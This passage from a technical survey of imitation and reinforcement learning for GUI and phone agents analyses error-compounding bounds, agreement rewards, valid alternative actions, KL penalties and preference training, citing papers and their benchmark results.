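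The derivation has to assume the worst case after the first mistake because ε measures mistakes only in the states the expert visits. We can drop this assumption if we measure ε in the states the agent reaches. As in DRIL's bound, let u be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert then takes over. Ross and colleagues show that the agent's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most uHε.

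The proof compares a series of mixed policies in which the agent acts for the first k steps and the expert finishes the task. Raising k by one changes a single action, in a state the agent has reached. This raises the cost by at most u if the agent disagrees with the expert there, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The expected number of disagreements over the whole task is Hε, which gives the bound of uHε.

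The bound grows linearly with the length of the task only if the expert could recover from any mistake in a few steps. Let u be the most steps that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards, and suppose the loss is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the end of the chain from the first section. A wrong turn at s3 adds four steps, because the agent has to start again. In a chain of 100 states, a wrong turn at the last one would add 101. When u grows with the length of the task, the bound is quadratic again.

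The linear bound applies to the indicator reward in closed-loop training. Every mistake goes unrewarded, so an agent that misses the reward on 1% of its steps loses at most 0.01uH. If episodes have a fixed length, the policy that maximises the reward misses it no more often than the expert does, as in Ciosek's proof. Ciosek's guarantee for endless tasks has a similar form, with a multiple of the expert's mixing time in place of u.

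### What interaction and known dynamics can gain

Rajaraman and colleagues asked how well any learner could do in the hardest tasks with a given number of states. The table shows how the loss grows with H for a deterministic expert. The last column gives the formulas' values for 100 states, a horizon of 100 and 10,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants. The total reward can't exceed 100, so a loss of 100 amounts to no guarantee.

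| What the learner has | Growth with H | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | H² | 100 |
| An expert to question during 10,000 practice episodes | H² | 100 |
| Demonstrations and exact knowledge of where actions lead | H^1.5 | 10 |
| Limit that no learner with this knowledge can beat | H | 1 |

Querying the expert doesn't improve the worst case. Some states remain unvisited after all the practice episodes, and in those states the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where the actions lead. This is compatible with the linear bound because a mistake in these tasks can lose most of the reward left in the episode.

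Knowing the dynamics helps, even without new answers from the expert. The algorithm behind the H^1.5 result copies the expert in demonstrated states. In other states, it chooses actions that keep its overall behaviour close to the recorded behaviour. The result doesn't cover agents trained on a fixed agreement reward, because they don't follow this algorithm. But these agents learn where their actions lead through practice, and that is the kind of knowledge that makes the improvement possible.

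### When cloning avoids the quadratic penalty

The H²ε bound takes the error rate as given, so it doesn't tell us how many demonstrations a long task requires. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied this question for cloning with log loss, the usual training loss for language models. It penalises the policy by −log of the probability it gives to each recorded action. With n demonstrations from a deterministic expert, the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

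8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here R is the largest total reward an episode can give, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses from.

The bound on the loss depends on the task length H only through R, the maximum total reward. If only final success earns a reward, then R = 1 and the bound is the same for any task length. If every step can earn 1, then R = H and the bound grows linearly with H. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the loss is at most 1.4% of R.

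The proof uses ρ, the probability that the agent and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. This probability is the same whichever of them is acting, because their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement, so the proof can switch from the expert's states to the agent's without the usual penalty. The loss is at most Rρ, and minimizing log loss reduces ρ in proportion to 1/n whatever the horizon H. The older analysis instead bounded the error on a single step at this rate and multiplied by H to cover the episode.

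The result depends on three conditions:

- **The expert is deterministic.** For a stochastic expert with rewards on every step, the worst case again requires a number of demonstrations that grows with H².
- **The candidate policies include the expert's.** Otherwise some error may remain however much data the learner has.
- **The policy uses the same parameters at every step**, as most neural networks do. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with H and the quadratic penalty returns.

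Clones did no worse as episodes became longer in experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards scaled so that longer episodes could not earn more. Tests on generating text gave a similar but less clear result.

Foster and colleagues have therefore changed the estimate of how much data long tasks need, but a mistake still does as much damage as before. A network that errs on 1% of the expert's steps after training can still have the losses shown in the first table.

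For agreement rewards, the guarantee holds in one special case. If an agent trained on recorded states with an indicator reward takes every recorded action with certainty, its log loss is zero, the lowest possible. If some errors remain, the policy with the highest reward may not have the lowest log loss, and the only general guarantee is the older one with the extra factor of H.

### Continuous actions

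The bounds so far treat the agent as agreeing with the expert only when their actions match exactly. If the agent always steers at 0.3001 where the expert steers at 0.3000, it counts as disagreeing on every step, so ε is 1 and the H²ε bound is useless.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, instead measure how far the agent's behaviour departs from the expert's. They construct tasks that look easy because the expert is smooth and deterministic and the effects of small disturbances die out. Yet when a smooth, deterministic agent trained only on demonstrations acts on its own, its error can exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows exponentially with H. For example, if an error grew by 10% per step, a deviation of 0.001 would reach 0.12 after 50 steps and 14 after 100.

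The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. An agent can't tell from the demonstrations which environment it is in. Each expert's behaviour is stable in its own environment but unstable in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. An agent that imitates well on the recorded states must therefore risk instability in one of the environments.

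This result covers every method that learns only from expert data, including graded rewards on recorded states, but not agents that practise. Even without practice, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better than ordinary cloning in a simulation of the hard case, and committing to four or eight actions at a time helped further. Plain cloning also avoids the problem if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough around the normal path. However, if disturbances grow by themselves, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential growth.

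These are worst cases. The walking robot in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, but its clones did not get worse as tasks got longer. Clicks on a phone screen are probably less affected too, because every click inside the same button has the same effect.

### Bounds for adversarial imitation

Adversarial methods learn their reward while the agent practises. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) proves that if the total reward is at most 1, the numbers of demonstrations and practice episodes required do not grow with the task length H, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent in this paper learns a model of the environment as well as a reward. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on how many reward functions are plausible, whereas the number needed for cloning depends on how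 many policies are plausible.

Cloning can still need less data when the expert is deterministic but the environment is random. Halving the error then takes about twice as many demonstrations with cloning and four times as many with the adversarial method, which also has to estimate how often the expert visits each state. In practice, however, with 64 demonstrations on a difficult simulated humanoid task, the adversarial method scored 5,816, compared with 343 for cloning and 1,614 for GAIL. The expert scored 5,885.

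Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, add penalties for large rewards and for departing from a reference policy. The number of demonstrations needed then grows linearly with the task length H, and halving the error takes only about twice as many, even for a stochastic expert. However, the error is measured on the penalised objective, and they caution that the result doesn't carry over directly to ordinary imitation. They use the same reward penalty as LS-IQ, but their algorithm updates the reward after every episode, whereas LS-IQ keeps its reward labels fixed.

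The table shows which of these results apply to fixed agreement rewards.

| Setting | Dependence on H | Applies to fixed agreement rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε on the expert's states | Loss of up to H²ε | Yes, for an indicator reward on recorded states |
| Error rate ε on the agent's own states | Loss of up to uHε | Yes, for an indicator reward in closed-loop training |
| Known dynamics | Loss grows with H^1.5 | No |
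| Cloning with log loss | None if the total reward is at most 1 | Only if the agent reproduces every recorded action |
| Continuous actions, smooth deterministic policy, no practice | Error can grow exponentially | Yes, for any reward on recorded states |
| Adversarial imitation with a learned model | None if the total reward is at most 1 | No |
| Adversarial imitation with both penalties | Demonstrations needed grow linearly | No |

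### Closed-loop and recorded-state training

In closed-loop training, the agent's incentive to return to the demonstrations comes from the second part of an action's value, the discounted value of the next state.

Recorded-state training usually ends each episode after one action, so the agent learns only from the immediate reward. This is equivalent to setting γ to 0, which cut SQIL's success on Lunar Lander from 0.89 to 0.41. Adding future rewards to the recorded steps alone would not teach the agent to recover, because it would still have no examples from states such as u.

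Lu, Ye and colleagues (2025) point out in *UI-S1* that in ordinary training on recorded states, a phone agent sees the expert's past actions, but in use it sees its own. In their method, the agent works through a recorded task with its own earlier actions and reasoning in the prompt. If its action matches the expert's, it moves on to the next recorded screen; otherwise, the method substitutes the expert's action and continues.

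Each step also earns discounted credit for later steps, up to the first mismatch. If matches earn 1, mismatches earn 0 and γ = 0.9, an agent that matches all three steps of a task gets 2.71 for the first step. A mismatch on the first step loses all 2.71, while a mismatch on the last loses only 1, so early mistakes count for more.

The table gives success rates on whole tasks, in per cent, for the same 7-billion-parameter model.

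| Training | AndroidWorld | AITW-Gen | AITW-Web | MiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 50.5 | 28.8 | 54.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.7 | 58.9 | 28.5 | 46.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on single recorded steps | 15.7 | 54.6 | 19.8 | 53.3 |
| Own history and future credit | 30.4 | 70.2 | 36.3 | 57.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then own history and future credit | 34.0 | 74.3 | 40.2 | 60.9 |

Single-step training gained the equivalent of one task out of 116 on AndroidWorld and did worse than fine-tuning on three of the four benchmarks. The new method did much better, although the agent still saw only screens that the expert had reached. The improvement must therefore come from the agent's own history, the future credit or both, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

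The usual step scores also predicted whole-task success poorly. Across the models Lu and colleagues compared, step accuracy on AndroidControl-High explained 47% of the variation in AndroidWorld success. A test that used the same kind of recorded tasks, but kept the agent's own history and stopped at the first mismatch, explained 93%.

In the comparison table in *SOLAR-RL* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), UI-TARS-7B-SFT beats GUI-Owl-7B on single steps, 78.0% to 72.7%, but completes only 33.3% of AndroidWorld tasks, against GUI-Owl-7B's 66.4%. The two models differ in much more than their reward, so this is evidence about single-step performance as a measure, not about either training method. The paper's own method, SOLAR-RL, joins recorded steps into simulated attempts and gives positive rewards only before the first failure. It completed 33.7% of AndroidWorld tasks, compared with 49.1%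 for another agent trained only on recordings, which had almost four times as many training steps.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent leaves the recorded path for only one step. At each expert state, it tries some other actions and observes the results. It then learns to predict those results, or to explain why the expert's action was better. This improved on plain imitation across eight environments without any reward. In the chain, the agent would learn that turning in s1 leads to u, which might help it avoid the mistake, but it would have no example of how to get out of u.

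### Rising step accuracy and falling task success

Ant Group's *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the clearest case of step accuracy improving while task completion gets worse. Its agents for phones and websites first trained on recorded steps, with rewards for the right format, action type, text and coordinates. Step accuracy rose steadily throughout this stage, but the share of whole tasks completed rose at first and then fell, on both phones and websites.

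Higher step accuracy would normally raise task success. If mistakes were independent and always caused the task to fail, raising step accuracy from 90% to 92% would raise success on ten-step tasks from 35% to 43%. The decline must involve something that average step accuracy doesn't measure. The agents may have become worse at recovering in states outside the recordings, or their mistakes may have spread across more tasks. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks of ten steps each. If it makes 50 mistakes, all in the same ten tasks, its step accuracy is 95% and it completes 90 tasks. If it makes 40 mistakes, each in a different task, its step accuracy rises to 96% but it completes only 60 tasks.

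Ant Group attributes the problem to rewards that improve individual actions without teaching the agent to combine them, and mentions differences between the training data and the benchmarks. To fix it, Ant Group added a second stage in which agents attempted whole tasks on real devices and earned a reward for success, which was smaller for longer routes. This changed both the reward and the states the agents trained in, so the result doesn't show which of the two caused the problem. An agreement reward in closed-loop training might also have helped, but the report doesn't include a test of one.

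Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, had more success with single steps. Their agent, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, had to prepare burgers in a simulated kitchen. They collected about 100 successful demonstrations per recipe from a 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned the small model on them. They then applied GRPO to single recorded steps, mainly with an indicator reward for matching the expert's action. The table shows success rates in ten new kitchens, averaged over three trials.

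| Recipe | Maximum steps in the task | Expert | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger | 10 | 53% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger | 15 | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Double cheeseburger | 23 | 20% | 13% | 30% |

Single-step training improved whole-task success on every recipe. The 70% success rate that the paper highlights for long tasks is for the cheeseburger; the rate for the longest recipe was 30%. With only ten kitchens, the result in one kitchen changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

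Hu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on success after training. They assume that each task has a unique shortest solution, which the expert follows, and they count only attempts that finish in the minimum number of steps. Any departure from the expert is then a failure, so the probability of success is

P(s) = average over the agent's actions of r(s, a) × P(s′)

where r is the indicator reward. Agreement multiplies along the path, whereas rewards in an ordinary return add up. If m steps remain, the theorem states that

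success after training ≥ success before training − 4δm

Here δ limits how much the policy's action probabilities can differ between a state it reaches in use and some training state with the same correct action.

The theorem limits how much worse training can make the agent, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement. With 23 steps left, it allows a drop of 92 percentage points at δ = 0.01 and 9 points at δ = 0.001.

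The theorem's assumptions also exclude the likely causes of the decline at Ant Group. It requires that training doesn't reduce agreement in any recorded state, so training can't fix mistakes in one task while causing new ones in another. It also requires every state encountered in use to resemble a training state, which rules out a large mismatch between the data and the benchmark. Finally, it counts a recovered attempt as a failure, so losing the ability to recover can't lower the measured success rate. Phone tasks usually allow detours, so all three causes are possible there.

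The experimental results are also compatible. Hu and colleagues compare models before and after GRPO, and Ant Group's agents also improved at first. A success curve would show whether the kitchen agent's performance also peaked during training. The kitchen tests allowed extra steps, so an agent could recover from a mistake and still succeed. On the longest recipe, the fine-tuned model's successful attempts took 27 steps on average, more than the 23 the task should need, and GRPO reduced this to 20. The agent's more direct routes after GRPO are consistent with the reward, but they aren't evidence that it got better at recovering.

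### How far the incentive to return reaches

As the SQIL example showed, the incentive to return fades with distance even in closed-loop training. Suppose an agent on a demonstrated path receives a reward of 1 per step forever, which is worth 1/(1 − γ). For an agent d steps away, returning immediately is worth γ^d/(1 − γ), and waiting one step first is worth γ times as much. The incentive to return immediately is the difference, γ^d.

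| Steps from the path | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 200 | practically 0 | 0.13 | 0.82 |

With γ = 0.9, errors in the estimated Q-values could easily hide the incentive at 50 steps. A higher γ extends the incentive over more steps, but it also makes loops more rewarding in tasks that end, as the section on episode endings showed. A time limit can also remove the incentive. An agent ten steps from the path with eight steps left in the episode can't earn another reward, so it has no reason to return.

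These values are for an agent that has already found the way back. If only one of two actions leads towards the path at each step, and a wrong choice loses all progress, a random attempt to return succeeds about once in 1,000 tries from 10 steps away and about once in a million from 20.

Better coverage of the task shortens these distances, but an agent is likely to meet more of the remaining gaps in a long task. If the demonstrations lack 0.5% of the expert's steps and the gaps are independent, about 10% of 20-step episodes contain at least one undemonstrated step, compared with 63% of 200-step episodes. In closed-loop training, an agent can learn to cross a short gap because the rewards on the far side give value to the steps before them. Recorded-state training provides no examples inside the gap, so the agent has to generalise from other states.

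In the kitchen tests, the agent trained on double cheeseburgers generalised to shorter recipes, making plain burgers in 50% of attempts and cheeseburgers in 37%, because its demonstrations included many of the same steps. The agent trained only on plain burgers never completed either of the longer recipes.

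## When several actions are right and only one was demonstrated

The bounds in the previous section mostly count any departure from the expert as a mistake, but on a computer many departures do no harm. *LiteGUI* (Wu, Cai et al., 2026) gives the example of creating a folder in the Ubuntu file manager. A user can right-click and choose from a menu, click an icon in the top bar, or press Ctrl+Shift+N. If the demonstrator pressed the keys, an agent that does the same earns a reward of 1, and we know its action was valid. An agent that clicks the icon earns 0, but so does one that closes the window. A reward of 0 may therefore mean either an error or an equally good route.

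### Partially verifiable rewards

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, define this asymmetry formally. Let A*(s) be the set of all actions that correctly advance the task from state s, and let ã(s) be the one action in that set that the demonstrator took. The reward is

r(s, a) = 1 if a = ã(s), and 0 otherwise

The indicator reward on recorded states, with one demonstrated action per state, is partially verifiable if a reward of 1 implies that the action a is in A*(s), the set of right actions in state s, but a reward of 0 does not imply that a is wrong. Graded rewards have the same weakness. For example, "x=3" received a lower text-similarity score because the expert had written "x=6/2".

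Even a reward of 1 can be wrong, because the recorded action may itself be wrong. Yang and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the steps in AndroidControl, a widely used set of recorded phone tasks, have the wrong action type or coordinates. For their tests, they filtered a sample of 500 steps down to 398.

### From match rate to task success

Yang and colleagues also prove a bound that connects agreement on recorded steps with success on whole tasks. It uses four quantities:

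- H is the number of steps in the task.
- M is the match rate, the average probability that the agent takes the demonstrated action in a recorded state.
- η is the average probability that it takes a valid action other than the demonstrated one in those states.
- C measures the shift between recorded and visited states. It is the largest ratio between how often the agent is in a state at some step and how often that state occurs in the recordings.

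The theorem states that

probability of success ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

The proof assumes that every failed attempt contains an invalid action. The probability of failure is then at most the sum of the probabilities of an invalid action at each of the H steps. In recorded states, the probability of an invalid action averages 1 − M − η. The agent visits no state more than C times as often as the recordings do, so its probability of an invalid action at any step is at most C(1 − M − η).

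The table applies the theorem to a task of ten steps with a match rate of 0.9.

| C | η | Invalid actions in recorded states | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 10% | none |
| 2 | 0.05 | 5% | none |

Two agents can have the same match rate even though one completes every task and the other completes none. Suppose every ten-step task includes one login screen, where the demonstrator clicked the login button, and both agents match the demonstrator on every other step. Both have a match rate of 0.9, but an agent that presses Enter on the login screen completes every task, while one that presses Cancel completes none.

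A rising match rate can mislead as well. Yang and colleagues compare two policies on a task with a single decision:

| Policy | Demonstrated action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Match rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Switching from the first policy to the second doubles the match rate but nearly halves success. Switching back would improve the agent, even though it would appear to do worse on recorded steps. The recordings alone aren't enough to correct for this because they don't label the other valid actions, so η is unknown.

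### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that an attempt can fail only if it contains an invalid action. An agent that scrolls harmlessly until time runs out violates this assumption, unless we count the scrolling as invalid.

The second condition is that the agent never enters a state missing from the recordings. If it does, the theorem gives no guarantee. This condition is hard to satisfy when the state includes the agent's own history.

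Requiring C = 1 is also stricter than it looks, because C compares the agent's states at a single step with recordings pooled over all steps. In the chain from the first section, the agent always starts in s1, but s1 makes up only a third of the recorded states, so C is 3 even for a perfect copy of the expert. If the state shows how many steps have passed, C is at least H, and the bound grows with the square of the horizon, like the older bounds. We can avoid this by averaging the agent's visits over all steps before taking the ratio. The proof still works, and a perfect copy then has C = 1, so the worked examples make more sense under this definition.

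Yang and colleagues conclude that the match rate predicts success if C is bounded and η is small or stable. However, the theorem shows only that the guarantee rises with the match rate. Actual success can be far above the guarantee because agents recover from some mistakes, so experiments are needed to test whether the match rate predicts success in practice.

### How training suppresses valid alternatives

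Suppose a model produces eight answers for the folder task. Two press the keys, four click the icon and two close the window. With the partially verifiable reward, GRPO gives the two matching answers an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other six an advantage of −0.58. It therefore discourages clicking the icon as much as closing the window. If none of the eight answers had pressed the keys, the model would have learned nothing from the four valid clicks.

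With enough training, the model always presses the keys. This does no harm in the recorded state, where the keys work. But the model may press the same keys in a program that doesn't support them, and it has fewer alternatives to try when nothing happens. Yang and colleagues argue that this loss of variety makes the model worse at recovering from mistakes. Part of the training also goes to learning which of several equally good routes one person happened to prefer.

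Their experiments fit this account. They fine-tuned vision-language models on 81,000 recorded steps, mostly from phones, then trained them further with GRPO on 40,000 of those steps. Without a safeguard, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out steps and success on whole tasks both fell. Ant Group reported a similar decline for UI-Venus-1.5. Outputs in their experiments also became much less varied, but that measure covers everything the model writes, including its reasoning, so it doesn't show that the model lost valid alternative actions.

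### Staying close to the initial policy

The safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the policy that training started from, π_ref. The algorithm subtracts β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) from its objective, where

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over the agent's outputs of log [π(output) / π_ref(output)]

This is zero if the two policies are identical. Much recent work on reinforcement learning for language models leaves the penalty out.

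The theoretical argument is that a small KL limits both unknowns in the theorem. If the KL is at most ε in every state, then

C ≤ C_ref + H√(2ε)/ρ  and  η ≤ δ + √(ε/2)

Here C_ref is the shift of the initial policy, ρ is the frequency of the rarest recorded state, and δ is the average probability that the initial policy gives to anything but the demonstrated action. The first bound is very loose. With ten steps, ε = 0.02 and 1,000 equally common states, it allows C to grow by 2,000. The second bound sets an upper limit on valid alternatives, so it does nothing to preserve them. The theory therefore supports using the penalty to make the match rate a steadier guide, but not to protect other good routes.

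The table shows the effect on a model with 3 billion parameters. The first two columns give the percentage of recorded phone steps on which the model matched the demonstration, first in a single attempt, then in at least one of four attempts. The last column gives its success on 115 live AndroidWorld tasks.

| Training | Match, one attempt | Match, four attempts | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
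| Before reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 64.6 | 13.0 |
| β = 0 | 49.8 | 58.0 | 21.7 |
| β = 0.001 | 55.8 | 65.8 | 25.2 |
| β = 0.01 | 51.5 | 64.8 | 21.7 |
| β = 0.05 | 49.8 | 66.1 | 20.0 |

The second column shows the narrowing most clearly. Without the penalty, training raised the score for one attempt but lowered the score for four attempts below its starting point. The penalty prevented that drop. Its effect on whole tasks was smaller. The model completed 29 tasks (25.2%) with the penalty and 25 (21.7%) without it, and the two stronger penalties did no better than none. In a second pair of runs, which started from a model with more conventional fine-tuning, the run with the penalty also completed four more tasks.

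The best penalty coefficient is too small to preserve the icon click directly. In the folder example, a model that goes from pressing the keys 25% of the time to always pressing them gains 0.75 in average reward, while the penalty is only 0.001 × log 4, or about 0.0014. The penalty may help more by limiting drift in the rest of the output, such as the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the match rate predicts success, using versions of their 3B and 7B models saved at different points in training. The correlation between match rate and AndroidWorld success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. Judging by the reported significance levels, each group had only about 14 versions. Versions from the same run are not independent, and mixing two model sizes can produce a correlation by itself if the larger model is better at both tests. The difference between the two correlations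 is therefore only suggestive.

### Weakening the negative updates

A reward of 1 is more trustworthy than a reward of 0, so the algorithm could give less weight to the zeros. Yang and colleagues multiply every negative advantage in a group by

λ = min(λ₀ + κp, 1)

where p is the share of answers in the group that match the demonstration, and λ₀ and κ are constants. The reasoning is that if the model already takes the demonstrated action most of the time, its remaining answers are more likely to be real errors and deserve the full penalty.

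For the 4B model, λ₀ is 0.5 and κ is 1.5. In the folder example, p is 0.25, so λ is 0.875 and the advantage of −0.58 becomes −0.51. With three or more matches in eight, λ is 1 and the advantage is unchanged. The method doesn't distinguish clicking the icon from closing the window, since both have the same advantage and the same λ.

On the 4B model, this change raised the match rate on phone steps from 59.8% to 62.3%. Success rose from 39.1% to 42.6% on AndroidWorld, again a difference of four tasks, and from 22.2% to 24.4% on WebArena-Lite-v2, a set of 154 tasks on locally hosted websites. All three measures improved, but the gains are small, and Yang and colleagues describe the method as sensitive to its settings. The settings for the 3B and 7B models leave λ at or very near 1 in almost every group with a match, so those models effectively trained with ordinary GRPO.

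On the 3B model, multiplying all negative advantages by a constant 0.75 or 0.9 gave AndroidWorld success rates of 19.1% and 20.0%, compared with 25.2% for the adaptive version. Yang and colleagues take this as support for adapting λ to each group. However, the adaptive version scored the same on all seven measures as the model trained with the KL penalty alone, so the comparison may show that weakening negative updates harmed this model.

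### Labelling several valid actions

A more direct remedy is to find out which other actions are valid. Wu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model propose five actions for each recorded state, removed duplicates, and asked people to mark the ones that would advance the task. Labelling 11,000 states took about 120 hours, or 39 seconds per state.

The reward compares the agent's action with every labelled action and keeps the best score:

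R(a) = maximum over labelled actions a* of match(a, a*)

The match score is a weighted average of the scores for action type, position and text, with weights of 10, 5 and 4, counting only the parts that apply. If the labels for the folder state include both the keys and the icon, a click on the icon scores 0 against the keys and 1 against the icon, so its reward is 1. In terms of the theorem, labelling moves probability from η, which nobody can measure, to M.

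The extra labels also raise the reward for some wrong actions. Once one click is valid, a click anywhere on the screen has the right type and earns at least 10/15 (0.67), whereas it would have earned 0 under the keys-only label. GRPO still ranks the correct click higher, but the gap is smaller than it first appears.

Wu and colleagues tested the reward on a 2-billion-parameter model. They first trained it by distillation, in which the small model wrote answers and learned from the token probabilities of a larger teacher that was given the labelled action closest to each answer. They then applied GRPO with different rewards. For the planning reward in the table, another language model scores the agent's list of subtasks. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether the model can locate items in stored screenshots, while OSWorld and Lite-Bench consist of live desktop tasks. All figures are percentages averaged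 over five runs.

| Training | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld | Lite-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.2 | 6.0 | 32.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6 | 3.3 | 38.0 |
| Distillation | 42.5 | 11.6 | 55.9 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with one valid action | 42.4 | 6.6 | 52.9 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with several valid actions | 42.7 | 11.8 | 60.6 |
| Distillation, then GRPO with several valid actions and planning reward | 43.1 | 13.2 | 63.1 |

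GRPO with a single valid action cut success on OSWorld from 11.6% to 6.6%, while accuracy on stored screenshots hardly changed. This is the strongest evidence that crediting only one action does harm. Crediting several actions avoided the drop. It added almost nothing to distillation on OSWorld, so there it mainly prevented harm, but it brought a real gain on Lite-Bench. These runs used no KL penalty, so they don't show whether staying close to the initial policy would have prevented the drop with less effort.

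The reward does not seem to have made the model more varied. On 50 test states with eight answers each, the share of valid answers rose from 57% after distillation to 64% after the full training, while the average number of different valid actions per state stayed at 0.66. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model did not collapse onto a narrow set of actions. But an average of 0.66 means 33 different valid actions across the 50 states, and a valid share of 64% requires at least 32 states with a valid answer, so at most one state can have produced two different valid actions. The reward encourages this because repeating one valid action earns as much as alternating between several. The likely benefit is that training no longer pushes the model off a good route it already tends to take.

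The labels are also incomplete. People judged only actions that the larger model proposed, so a valid but unusual action still counts as a mismatch.

### Preferring the expert's action to the model's own

Chen and Yuille (2026), in *Agentic-DPO*, use recorded trajectories differently. For each recorded state, the current model proposes four actions. The method discards any that it can't read or that amount to the expert's action, such as the same tool call with its arguments in another order. It then takes the most probable remaining action as the rejected one, a⁻, and trains the model to prefer the expert's action, a⁺, by minimising

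−log σ(β[log(π(a⁺)/π(a⁻)) − log(π_ref(a⁺)/π_ref(a⁻))])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), π_ref is the model after an initial round of fine-tuning, and β is smaller for longer actions. The loss falls as the model raises the expert's action relative to the rejected one, compared with where it started. An ordinary fine-tuning loss with a weight of 0.5 keeps the expert's action itself probable.

This addresses the model's likely mistakes, but it doesn't solve the problem of valid alternatives and can make it worse, because the procedure doesn't check whether the rejected action would have worked. If the model usually clicks the icon, the icon click becomes the rejected action, even if it would have worked.

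The results are nevertheless good. The table shows step accuracy on Mind2Web, a set of recorded web tasks, and whole-task success on the retail part of τ-bench, where the agent uses a shop's tools while talking to a simulated customer. The method in the second row rewrites the recordings in several formats, for example with renamed tools, as does Agentic-DPO.

| Training | Mind2Web, 2B | τ-bench, 2B | Mind2Web, 9B | τ-bench, 9B |
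|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 35.4 | 18.0 | 45.6 | 21.7 |
| Fine-tuning on rewritten recordings | 42.1 | 22.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 |
| GRPO with live practice | – | 32.1 | – | 40.0 |
| Agentic-DPO | 52.3 | 35.2 | 64.4 | 41.4 |

With the 9B model, Agentic-DPO matched GRPO on τ-bench within the noise between runs. Each training step took 1.6 times as long as a fine-tuning step, compared with 13.6 times for GRPO. Match rate and task success rose together here, which suggests that rejecting valid alternatives did little harm overall. Mind2Web results alone can't show this harm, because the benchmark also credits only the recorded action.

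The preference loss works much better when combined with the fine-tuning loss. On StableToolBench, a test of tool use, the 2B model scored 90.9% with both, 83.4% with fine-tuning on rewritten recordings alone, and 72.5% when Chen and Yuille dropped the fine-tuning loss after the initial round. In their simplified analysis of the start of training, the two losses push the model in the same direction, with weights of β/2 and 0.5. Since β is 0.008, the preference loss contributes less than 1% of the total. Some of the gain may therefore come from further fine-tuning rather than from the rejected actions.

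### When one demonstrated action is enough

The problem is small when a step has practically one right answer, as in locating an item on a screen. That task also has only one step, so H = 1 and η = 0, and a match rate of 0.9 with C = 1 guarantees 90% success. When Yang and colleagues trained two models on 40,000 such examples, accuracy rose steadily and levelled off after about 200 updates, without the declines they had seen on longer tasks. Scores on two benchmarks correlated at about 0.98 even without a KL penalty.

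A standard format removes alternatives that differ only in notation. Tool calls suit this well because a program can put the arguments in a fixed order before comparing them. But a standard format can't show that two different tools would work equally well.

Filtering can also remove ambiguous steps. Yang and colleagues had a model predict each recorded step ten times and dropped the step if fewer than 30% of the predictions matched it. Together with a check on coordinates, this raised the match rate of a fine-tuned 3B model by 4.5 points on phone tasks. The filter removes wrong labels and probably many steps with several good answers. But it also removes steps where the demonstrator did something right that the filtering model seldom does, and those may be the most useful to learn from.

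Finally, the reward can depend on an action's effect. In *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list changes to a web address, a page's structure or a database as possible evidence. A check that the new folder exists would give the same reward whether the agent used the menu, the icon or the keys. The agent has to carry out its action before the check can be made, because a recording shows only what followed the demonstrator's action. They also warn against assuming that these checks are complete or impossible to game. A check for the folder would still pass if the agent had deleted a file on the way or hadn't used a required method. Lite-Bench does enforce the method, counting a file task as failed if the agent completes it by typing commands in a terminal, because the benchmark is meant to test use of the graphical interface.

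## When the expert knows more, can do more or makes mistakes

The expert's action can be wrong for the agent when the expert acts on information the agent lacks, when the two can perform different actions, or when the expert makes mistakes. A reward of 1 for matching that action can then be just as misleading as a reward of 0 for a valid alternative, which the previous section described.

### An expert who never needs to look

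Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. The expert knows the right door and opens it at once. The agent doesn't know, but it can spend one step looking through the keyholes. If the prize is worth 1 and γ = 0.9, looking first gives a return of 0.9, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. The table compares these returns with the indicator reward under three ways of scoring.

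| Reward | Look first, then open | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Indicator reward on what the agent sees | 0 | 1 |
| Indicator reward on the prize's position, single recorded steps | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indicator reward on the prize's position, closed-loop training | 0.9 | 0.5 |

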